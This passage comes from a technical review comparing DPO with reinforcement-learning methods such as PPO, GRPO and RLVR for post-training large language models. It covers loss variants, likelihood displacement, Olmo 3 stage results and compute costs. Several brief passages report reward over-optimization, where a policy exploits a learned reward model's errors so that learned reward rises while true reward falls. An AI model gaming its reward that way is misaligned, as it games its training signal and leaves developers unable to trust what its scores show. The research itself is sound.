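| Reward-aware preference optimization, squared form | $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta(u_w - u_l) - \eta(r^*_w - r^*_l)\big)^2$ | Treating narrow and clear preferences alike |

The likelihood term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. It is the most direct remedy for displacement because it gives the two outcomes in the worked example different losses. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the total loss is 0.763 if the preferred answer becomes more likely and 0.863 if both answers become less likely. In the safety experiment, such a term stopped the refusal rate from dropping, but filtering out pairs with similar answers raised it more. Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 were both trained with a likelihood term.

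Length normalization matters because log-ratios add up over tokens. If the policy raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 2 for a 200-token answer and by 1 for a 100-token answer. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but $\beta$ then has to be much larger because the averages are small.

SimPO also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model. Its score is the policy's own average log-probability, so an answer that is still improbable can't score highly just because its probability has risen. The constant $\gamma$ sets a target margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Without a reference model, however, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point.

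With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO's fixed target is a log-ratio gap of 5, so the loss would push the gap of 10 in the worked example back toward 5. This fits the milder over-optimization that Rafailov and colleagues saw with IPO. But IPO's loss depends only on the gap, so it is the same whether the preferred answer's probability rises or both answers' probabilities fall, as long as the gap is the same. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well.

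NVIDIA developed reward-aware preference optimization as an improvement on DPO for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method fits the size of the gap between $r^*_w$ and $r^*_l$, the scores an explicit reward model gives the preferred and rejected responses, whereas ordinary DPO in effect treats every gap as infinite. The parameter $\eta$ sets the scale of the rewards. If $\eta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 gives a target log-ratio gap of 2, and a reward gap of 3 gives a target of 30.

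NVIDIA's original version replaces the squared difference with the KL divergence between two predicted preferences, $\sigma\big(\eta(r^*_w - r^*_l)\big)$ and $\sigma\big(\beta(u_w - u_l)\big)$. Apart from a constant, this divergence has the same form as the weighted loss Mistral uses in online DPO.

Sun and colleagues compared several losses on Llama 3 models, treating scores from Nemotron's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. At 70 billion parameters, offline DPO beat the SFT model on 81.7% of held-out prompts, compared with 79.6% for SimPO and 78.7% for the KL form of the reward-aware loss, which fits the size of the reward gap. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.5%, 71.6% and 69.1%. In this test, the reward-aware loss showed no gain over well-tuned DPO.

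### Replacing the KL divergence

Another approach changes the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $f(t) = t \log t$, this is the KL divergence. Other choices of $f$ lead to a loss like DPO's, with $f'(t)$ in place of the log-ratio:

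$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

The slope $f'(t)$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the partition function no longer cancels. To resist displacement, $f$ must also have its minimum at $t = 1$ or higher.

The KL divergence meets the first condition but fails the second, because $t \log t$ is lowest at about 0.37. This matters because the DPO loss also fits another objective that penalizes changes only to answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that objective cuts every answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability.

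SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Its slope is $\log t / t$, so it acts like DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as an answer loses probability. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers have fallen to −1 and −3, DPO's margin is only 0.2, so training keeps pushing the answers apart. SquaredPO's margin is already about 5.75, so training has almost stopped pushing them apart before either has fallen very far.

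The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and measured each policy's win rate against the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly resists over-optimization here, but it barely improves on the starting model. DPO's best result, after one pass, was slightly but not significantly higher. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, and they trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA) rather than the full network. They proved that their second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

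### What β controls

Some apparent failures of DPO may come from how developers set $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that it also shrinks the training steps, because $\beta$ multiplies the gradient. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, the slope of the loss has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Suppose training effectively stops once this falls to some small value $\tau$. The policy then reaches

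$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

provided $\beta$ is above $2\tau$. Below that, it hardly moves at all. With $\tau$ at 0.001, $\Delta$ is about 46 for a $\beta$ of 0.1, about 220 for 0.01, and zero for 0.002. Tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same rise and fall. Common optimizers that adapt their step size partly hide the effect, but it returns when $\beta$ is very small.

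Loss values are also misleading when $\beta$ varies. A loss of 0.313 could mean a $\Delta$ of 10 with $\beta$ at 0.1, or a $\Delta$ of 100 with $\beta$ at 0.01. In one experiment, two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their AlpacaEval win rates by about 14 points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by $\beta$ and shifting it so that it starts at zero:

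$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

This has the same optimum as DPO, and he doesn't claim that it produces better models. It separates the choice of $\beta$ from that of the learning rate, which makes DPO easier to tune fairly. The experiments used models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, again with LoRA.

### Which failures PPO shares

PPO over-optimizes too, and a large policy doesn't prevent it. In the Llama 3 experiments, Sun and colleagues also trained policies online with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no value network. The 70-billion-parameter policy beat the SFT model 78.5% of the time when it trained on the true judge's scores, but 52.6% of the time when it trained on a reward model learned from the preference pairs. With the online version of the reward-aware loss, the same change lowered the win rate from 85.7% to 52.9%.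 During training on the learned reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward dropped.

Offline DPO did far better than either, at 81.7%. So online training with a poor reward model can do worse than offline DPO, even at 70 billion parameters. But the team ran each 70-billion-parameter setting only once, didn't test PPO itself, and made no special effort to train a strong reward model.

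Likelihood displacement is mainly a problem for offline training on pairs. PPO can also shift probability to unfamiliar answers, but the reward model scores those answers once the policy produces them. In the safety example, a policy that began to comply with dangerous requests would soon produce such answers during training, and they would receive low scores if the reward model detected the problem. Yan and colleagues attribute much of PPO's advantage over DPO to avoiding displacement. Online DPO should get most of the same protection.

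## Tasks whose answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks became the centrepiece of training recipes in 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. It traces the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) to the Tülu 3 team.

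### RLVR with GRPO, step by step

Developers often run RLVR with GRPO. Each training step goes roughly like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt.
2. The program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the policy takes a gradient step with PPO's clipped objective.

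Suppose the policy writes four answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If only one is correct, the correct answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the advantages in the first example into +1 and −1. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) omit this division in *Olmo 3*, their paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters, because it inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard prompts. If one answer in eight is correct, for example, the division raises that answer's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65. They also discard groups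 whose rewards are all the same and sample new ones to keep the batch full.

### Why a win for RLVR is not a win for PPO

In ordinary RLHF, PPO and DPO learn from the same human preferences. RLVR instead learns from known solutions and tests. If RLVR improves a model that DPO has already trained on human preferences, the gain might come from the more reliable reward, the newly generated answers, the extra mathematics prompts, the additional training or the optimizer. If the optimizer is GRPO, it is a variant of PPO rather than PPO itself.

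When a program checks the answers, a policy can't raise its score by exploiting the errors of a learned reward model. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty and saw no over-optimization. But a checker can still reward a right number reached through faulty reasoning, and training on a single kind of task can damage performance on others. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on prompts with precise formatting constraints, the model's scores on those constraints rose but its chat scores fell.

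A fair comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning would give both methods the same checker and train both on answers generated during training. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model and found no clear difference in mathematics between online DPO and GRPO.

The gradients may explain this. If DPO trains on every correct-wrong pair while the policy still equals the reference model, all pairs have the same weight. With two correct and two wrong answers, each answer appears in two of the four pairs, so the update raises the log-probability of each correct answer as strongly as it lowers that of each wrong one. GRPO's update does the same. With one correct answer and three wrong ones, DPO raises the log-probability of the correct answer three times as strongly as it lowers that of each wrong one, which matches GRPO's advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. The two methods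 therefore start in the same direction, leaving aside any adjustment for length or standard deviation. They diverge later because DPO gives less weight to pairs once the implicit reward ranks them correctly, while GRPO's advantages depend only on the latest rewards.

### Training on correct and incorrect solutions

Developers were already using DPO on checkable tasks before reasoning models became dominant. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, 2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

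In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. The team compared the final answers with the known ones and made 10 pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. If the model had found no correct solution, they used the human-written one. They then trained on these 55,000 to 60,000 pairs and started the next round with the new model, which also became the reference model. In the last two rounds, they sampled at a higher temperature to keep getting enough wrong solutions.

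The loss was DPO's plus a likelihood term on the correct solution, averaged over its tokens. These are the accuracies on the GSM8K test set:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO without the likelihood term, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
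| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

Without the likelihood term, the correct solutions lost probability during training and DPO did worse than simple imitation. This looks like likelihood displacement again, since a wrong solution can share most of its text with a correct one.

Training on newly generated solutions also helped. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% accuracy, while a second round with new solutions gave 78.0%. But the gains shrank quickly, from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth, which Pang and colleagues attribute partly to reusing the same problems. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose only from 12.5% to 20.8%.

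The model is one of the larger ones in published experiments of this kind, and the result shows that iterative DPO can teach a 70-billion-parameter model to solve problems it often got wrong. However, none of the GSM8K baselines used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how PPO or GRPO would have done from the same starting point.

### The problem with long answers

Solutions to grade-school problems are short. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and Ettinger and colleagues report an average of 14,628 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. This is awkward for DPO because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

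$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by an average of 0.01 per token, which makes each token about 1% more likely. For simplicity, suppose also that the rejected answer's log-probability hasn't changed.

| | 200-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
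|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | 10 |
| Predicted chance that the preferred answer wins | 55% | 99.995% |
| Weight of the pair in the gradient | 0.45 | 0.00005 |

The model has changed equally little per token in both cases. But the sigmoid is saturated for the long answer, so that pair has almost stopped contributing to training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.002 would reduce the long answer's reward to 0.2 and the short answer's to 0.004, so no single $\beta$ suits a dataset that mixes short and long answers.

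Summing log-probabilities over tokens gives longer answers extra weight, and this problem also becomes more serious. If the preferred answer has 10,000 tokens and the rejected one 12,000, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 produces a margin of −2 when β = 0.1, which the loss penalizes as a serious ranking error.

With length normalization, both answers in the table have the same reward, 0.001, and neither saturates the sigmoid, but $\beta$ has to be larger. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct with a $\beta$ of 5 and sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. A $\beta$ of 5 is sensible if the reward is averaged over tokens, because a margin of 1 then requires an average gap of 0.2 per token. If the reward were summed instead, even the 200-token answer would have a reward of 10.

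Length normalization has its own drawbacks. When the two answers differ in length, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels as it does in the derivation of DPO, so the loss is no longer equivalent to the RLHF objective. Dividing by length also reduces each token's gradient. If the pairs have equal weight, a decisive mistake in a 10,000-token answer gets one fiftieth of the correction it would get in a 200-token answer.

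GRPO avoids saturation because a correct answer's advantage doesn't grow with its length, but the method of averaging still matters. The original version averages within each answer, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong one. Ettinger and colleagues remove this bias by dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

### Which token earned the reward

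A wrong solution may contain 9,000 correct tokens and one mistake. Ideally, training would lower the probability of the mistake and leave the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. DPO seems poorly suited to this because its derivation treats the whole answer as a single choice.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss from a description in which each token is a separate choice. For the optimal policy, they obtain

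$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward given at token $t$, which is zero until the checker scores the finished answer. $V^*_t$ is the optimal policy's expected reward from that point on, minus the KL penalty. The left side is one token's share of the implicit reward, so it measures how much that token raised or lowered the answer's expected reward, net of the penalty.

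For example, let $\beta$ be 0.1 and the reward for a correct answer be 1. Suppose that from some point in a solution, the reference model would reach the correct answer half the time, and that a sign error lowers this to 1%. The value then falls from about 0.93 to 0.54. The token with the error has an implicit reward of −0.39, and the optimal policy makes it about 50 times less likely than the reference model does.

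So a DPO policy can in principle assign credit to individual tokens, and the derivation shows that it can represent any token-by-token reward, up to changes that leave the best policy the same. But the equation describes the optimum, and the data contain only one preference label per pair, so DPO has to infer each token's credit by comparing answers. When two solutions open with exactly the same words, the gradients from that opening cancel, and training acts only on the tokens after the solutions diverge. When two long solutions differ from the start, the loss on that pair doesn't separate the error from the correct tokens around it, and only other pairs can help identify it.

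GRPO has the same limitation because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. PPO's value network is meant to give each token its own advantage, but earlier work has found such networks hard to train for language models. On this point, the choice between DPO and the most common form of RLVR therefore makes little difference.

### DPO's reward inside reinforcement learning

DPO's formula for the token-level reward can also be used within reinforcement learning. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains implicit reward models to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each. The log-ratios of individual tokens then serve as a process reward, a score for each step of a solution, without anyone having to label the steps. The reward models were useful for picking the best of several solutions, but only one of them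 became better at writing solutions, and it was the worst at scoring them.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, therefore keep the reward model separate from the policy. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of the SFT model: the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference. Each step works as follows.

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks them. The method drops prompts that are too easy or too hard.
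2. Each token gets a reward of $\beta$ times the log of its probability ratio between the reward model and the reference, with $\beta$ at 0.05.
3. The reward model trains on the checker's verdicts for these same solutions. This loss needs no pairs, only a label for each solution.
4. The policy takes a clipped PPO step. Its advantages combine the token rewards with the checker's verdict, each measured against the average of the other solutions in the group.

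Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with reinforcement learning on the checker's verdict alone. After 240 steps, scores on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without the token rewards, up from 28.8% for the SFT model. PRIME also needed only about 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. A reward model trained beforehand on extra solutions and then frozen gave worse results than one retrained during the run, as one would expect if a policy soon moves away from the answers its reward model has seen.

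*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) retested PRIME from the same SFT model and found an improvement from 23.3 to 36.0 on its own set of benchmarks. This confirms a large gain over SFT but doesn't show how much of it came from the token rewards. The paper, which proposes a rival method, criticizes PRIME because its token rewards are limited by what the reward model can learn from final verdicts during the run. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly describes token-level implicit rewards as noisy and often poor at generalizing, which agrees with the earlier experiments on implicit reward models.

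*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act over several steps. It trains the reward model with a loss like DPO's on pairs of whole attempts, then uses that model to score each action instead of each token. In both methods, DPO's formula gives reinforcement learning more detailed feedback but doesn't replace it.

### DPO before RLVR in Olmo 3

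Olmo 3 offers the most detailed public evidence on how DPO and RLVR work together, because the team published scores after every stage. Its two main versions are Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, a language model judges the answers to general chat prompts, so the stage isn't purely RLVR.

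The team built the DPO pairs for Think with delta learning, which is based on the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either is. The preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better and did not use a program to check.

In a test on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers paired with the weak ones raised it to 72.9. The model had little left to gain from imitating Qwen3 32B, but it could still learn from the contrast between the preferred and weak answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had already found that an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model could learn from pairs whose preferred answers came from a model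 with only 3 billion parameters. DPO on these pairs did as well as DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, and was 0.4 points ahead on average.

These results qualify the case for fresh answers. Offline pairs written entirely by other models can be very useful if the contrast between them is large and relevant. The scores for the 32-billion-parameter models show what DPO added and what it left for reinforcement learning:

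| Model and benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Think, OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| Think, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Think, IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Think, AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
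| Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | – |
| Instruct, OMEGA | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 | – |
| Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | – |
| Instruct, IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | – |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | – |

On AIME 2025, DPO accounted for 4.5 of the 6.3 points that Think had gained after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After 2,300 steps the total gain was 11.9 points, and the scores had not levelled off when the team ran out of compute and stopped. DPO, by contrast, worked best when they stopped it early. Reinforcement learning also lowered chat quality, and the longer run erased all of DPO's gains there.

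The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model without the DPO stage. These are averages over ten benchmarks, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Stages | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 |

DPO alone scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning alone, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning scored highest. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than SFT. The final score supports this, but reinforcement learning added less after DPO (1.4 points) than after SFT (1.8). The gains from the two methods look roughly additive, with a little overlap.

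The evidence is also thin. Each score comes from a single evaluation run. Including DPO gave a 2.2-point advantage, but about a third of that came from GPQA, a set of science questions that was the noisiest benchmark in the team's measurements. On OMEGA, which reinforcement learning targeted directly, the models with and without DPO ended up about equal. The advantage lasted mainly on tasks that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as chat.

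DPO might still help the GRPO training that follows it. DPO raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct, and GRPO can learn only from groups that contain at least one correct attempt. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. At a 10% success rate, the chance rises to 57%.

### Substitute or preparation

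On checkable tasks, DPO now serves mostly as preparation for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 uses it this way, and so does a mixture-of-experts model from AMD with 16 billion total parameters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMD's model goes through DPO with delta learning before reinforcement learning and distillation from several specialist models. But the DPO stage is optional, since Lambert and Timbers outline recipes for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 that combine SFT and reinforcement learning without it.

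Developers' preference for reinforcement learning on these tasks doesn't prove that DPO couldn't work. Offline DPO seems a poor substitute, since Lanchantin and colleagues measured smaller gains from it and reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 much further after DPO. Online DPO with the same checker is a more serious candidate because it matched GRPO in mathematics at 8 billion parameters. But neither that experiment nor the one on Llama 2 involved answers of 10,000 tokens or more, where the summed reward saturates and DPO needs a modified loss. A direct test would continue training Olmo 3's DPO model with online DPO instead of GRPO, using the same prompts, checkers and number of steps. The model, data and code are public.

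## Compute, memory and engineering at hundreds of billions of parameters

Such a test is affordable with Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters, but much less affordable at 405 billion, where the networks alone fill the memory of dozens of processors. Lower cost is the most practical argument for DPO at this size. How much DPO saves depends on which versions of the two methods we compare and how efficient the software is.

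### Fitting the networks into memory

A frozen network needs memory only for its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. A network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which stores a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of the gradient. At 405 billion parameters, a frozen network needs 0.81 terabytes (TB) and one in training needs about 6.5 TB.

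| Method at 405 billion parameters | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all networks full-size | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 14.6 TB |
| GRPO with a full-size reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 8.1 TB |
| PPO with an 8-billion value network and a checking program | Policy, small value network | Reference | 7.4 TB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 7.3 TB |
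| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 6.5 TB |

Full-size PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, mainly because of the value network. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that this network is usually about as large as the policy. But in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 405-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter value network, which takes only 0.13 TB. They also needed no reward model, because a checking program provided the rewards. Together, these savings bring PPO's total memory to within 2% of DPO's. The small value network may predict rewards less well, and the team suggests trying larger ones.

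The last row of the table depends on offline DPO's answers being fixed. The reference model can process the whole dataset once before training, after which only its log-probabilities are needed. Lambert and colleagues did this at 70 billion parameters. They also processed the preferred and rejected answers one after the other instead of together, which saved more memory. Training losses were nearly identical with and without the two changes. PPO and GRPO can't compute these probabilities in advance because they generate answers during training, but they can drop the reference model if they drop the KL penalty, as Olmo 3 did.

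The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to compute gradients. It also leaves out the extra copy of the policy that writes answers in online training (another 0.81 TB) and the cache this copy keeps for every unfinished answer. These omissions are large. Most of the runs below used NVIDIA's H100 GPU (graphics processor), which has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 180 H100s could hold the 14.6 TB in the first row. But *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, puts the minimum for PPO on Llama 3.1 405B at 512 H100s, even with a small reward model.

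### Writing answers one token at a time

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation in PPO, GRPO and DPO. It separates work, the total number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must run in order.

Their formulas allow a rough count of the work. Let $c$ be the cost of running one token forward through a network. The backward pass that computes the gradients costs about $2c$, so training on a token costs $3c$. If all the networks are the same size and each answer is used for one update, the cost per token is:

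| Operation | PPO | GRPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the answer | $c$ | $c$ | – |
| Reference model computes probabilities | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Reward model scores the answer | $c$ | $c$ | – |
| Value network makes predictions | $c$ | – | – |
| Policy trains | $3c$ | $3c$ | $3c$ |
| Value network trains | $3c$ | – | – |
| Total | $10c$ | $6c$ | $4c$ |

By this count, PPO does 2.5 times as much work per token as DPO, and GRPO does 1.5 times as much. Online DPO with a reward model needs $6c$ of compute per token, the same as GRPO.

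The difference in depth is far larger. A policy must choose each token before it can generate the next, so an answer of $T$ tokens takes about $T$ forward passes in sequence. DPO trains on finished answers and can process all their tokens in parallel, so its depth doesn't grow in proportion to $T$.

Generation also uses GPUs inefficiently. To produce each token, a dense model reads all its weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so 16 of them need at least 15 milliseconds to read 0.81 TB of weights. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes at least 15 seconds and a 10,000-token answer at least two and a half minutes, however fast the GPUs can calculate. Generating many answers at once lets them share each reading of the weights, but it doesn't make any single answer finish sooner.

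*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes 50% to 80% of each training step in reinforcement learning. The longest answers cause most of the delay. In the paper's data, the longest 1% of answers were over ten times as long as the median one. If training waits for the whole batch, most of the GPUs sit idle while a few answers finish.

Besta and colleagues caution that generation isn't always the bottleneck. Developers can start scoring finished answers while the policy is still writing others, and they can assign more GPUs to whichever stage is slower. The best division of GPUs depends heavily on answer length. Tülu 3's 405-billion-parameter run limited answers to 1,024 tokens and used 16 of its 256 GPUs for generation. For AMD's Instella-MoE, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, Liu and colleagues used 16 of 24 GPUs for generation.

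### What the Tülu 3 runs cost

Lambert and colleagues published running times for DPO and for the RLVR stage that followed it, in which they used PPO.

| Stage and model size | H100s | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8 billion | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| DPO, 70 billion | 64 | 19 | 1,216 |
| RLVR, 8 billion | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| RLVR, 70 billion | 48 | 60 | 2,880 |
| RLVR, 405 billion | 256 | 46 | 11,776 |

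These figures aren't a fair comparison of the algorithms because the two stages used different prompts and served different purposes. In a separate experiment by the same team, both methods used the same prompts and achieved similar average scores. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, and DPO took about 4 hours on one. That is a 14-fold difference in machine time, compared with a 2.5-fold difference in work per token. Slow generation probably explains part of the remaining difference, but the two runs may also have processed different numbers of tokens.

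If GPU-hours grow in proportion to the number of parameters, DPO on a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 7,000 GPU-hours for the same number of preference pairs as the 70-billion run (more than 330,000). The RLVR run at 405 billion parameters used more GPU-hours than that in only 75 training steps, after which the team stopped for lack of compute.

*Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025), a post by Ai2, which built the model, gives timings for a typical iteration of this run. Generating answers took about 550 seconds, sending the new weights to the generating GPUs took 25 seconds, and training took 1,500 seconds.

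Lambert and colleagues ran generation and training at the same time, with the policy always learning from the second most recent batch of answers, so the two times can't simply be added. With full overlap, an iteration would take about 1,525 seconds and 75 of them about 32 hours. With no overlap, they would take about 2,075 seconds and 43 hours. The reported 46 hours is closer to the second estimate, but hardware failures forced the team to restart the run fairly often, so we can't tell from the total how well the overlap worked. Training took longer than generation here, as one might expect with short answers.

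### Cheaper reinforcement learning

Better software has since made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient. The baseline in Meta's LlamaRL experiments alternates between generation and training on the same GPUs, while LlamaRL runs both at once on separate GPUs.

Running two jobs at once doesn't save time by itself. Suppose that 100 GPUs take 40 seconds to generate a batch and 60 seconds to train on it. If 40 GPUs only generate and 60 only train, each job takes 100 seconds, the same as before. Wu and colleagues show where the saving comes from with a simple model of the time per step:

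$$T_{\text{in turn}} = \frac{B\,m}{G}\,(\eta_t + \eta_g), \qquad T_{\text{at once}} = \frac{B}{G}\,\max\!\left(\frac{m_t\,\eta_t}{\theta},\; \frac{m_g\,\eta_g}{1-\theta}\right)$$

$B$ is the number of answers, $G$ the number of GPUs, and $\theta$ the share of GPUs that train. One copy of the model takes time $\eta_t$ to train on an answer and $\eta_g$ to generate one. Each copy is spread over $m$ GPUs in the baseline, while LlamaRL uses $m_t$ for training and $m_g$ for generation. With the best choice of $\theta$, the second formula becomes $\frac{B}{G}(m_t\eta_t + m_g\eta_g)$, which improves on the baseline only if LlamaRL's copies need fewer GPUs or run faster. They do, because a GPU with only one job doesn't have to keep memory free for the other.

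The measurements for the 405-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 H100s and 2,048 answers per step, follow this pattern:

| System | GPUs per copy, training | GPUs per copy, generation | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64 | 64 | 635.8 |
| LlamaRL | 32 | 32 | 240.8 |
| LlamaRL | 16 | 16 | 100.5 |
| LlamaRL with 8-bit generation | 16 | 8 | 59.5 |

The setup in the last row is 10.7 times as fast as the baseline, though some of that gain comes from generating with less precise 8-bit numbers. The speed-up was 2.5 times at 8 billion parameters and 4 times at 70 billion, so the largest model benefited most. Sending new weights to the generating GPUs took about 2 seconds.

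The Tülu 3 run at 405 billion parameters used about 305 GPU-seconds per answer, Meta's baseline about 318, and the fastest version of LlamaRL about 30. The comparison is rough because the tasks and answer lengths differ, but it suggests that much of the heavy GPU use in Tülu 3's reinforcement learning came from the software rather than the algorithm.

There are two reasons for caution about LlamaRL's speed. It trains on answers from a slightly older policy, so it multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, capped at a value between 2 and 10. Without this correction, training was sometimes unstable. Wu and colleagues checked that quality didn't suffer, but only for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The set-up they describe also uses a checking program and no value network, so 59.5 seconds isn't the time for full PPO on human preferences.

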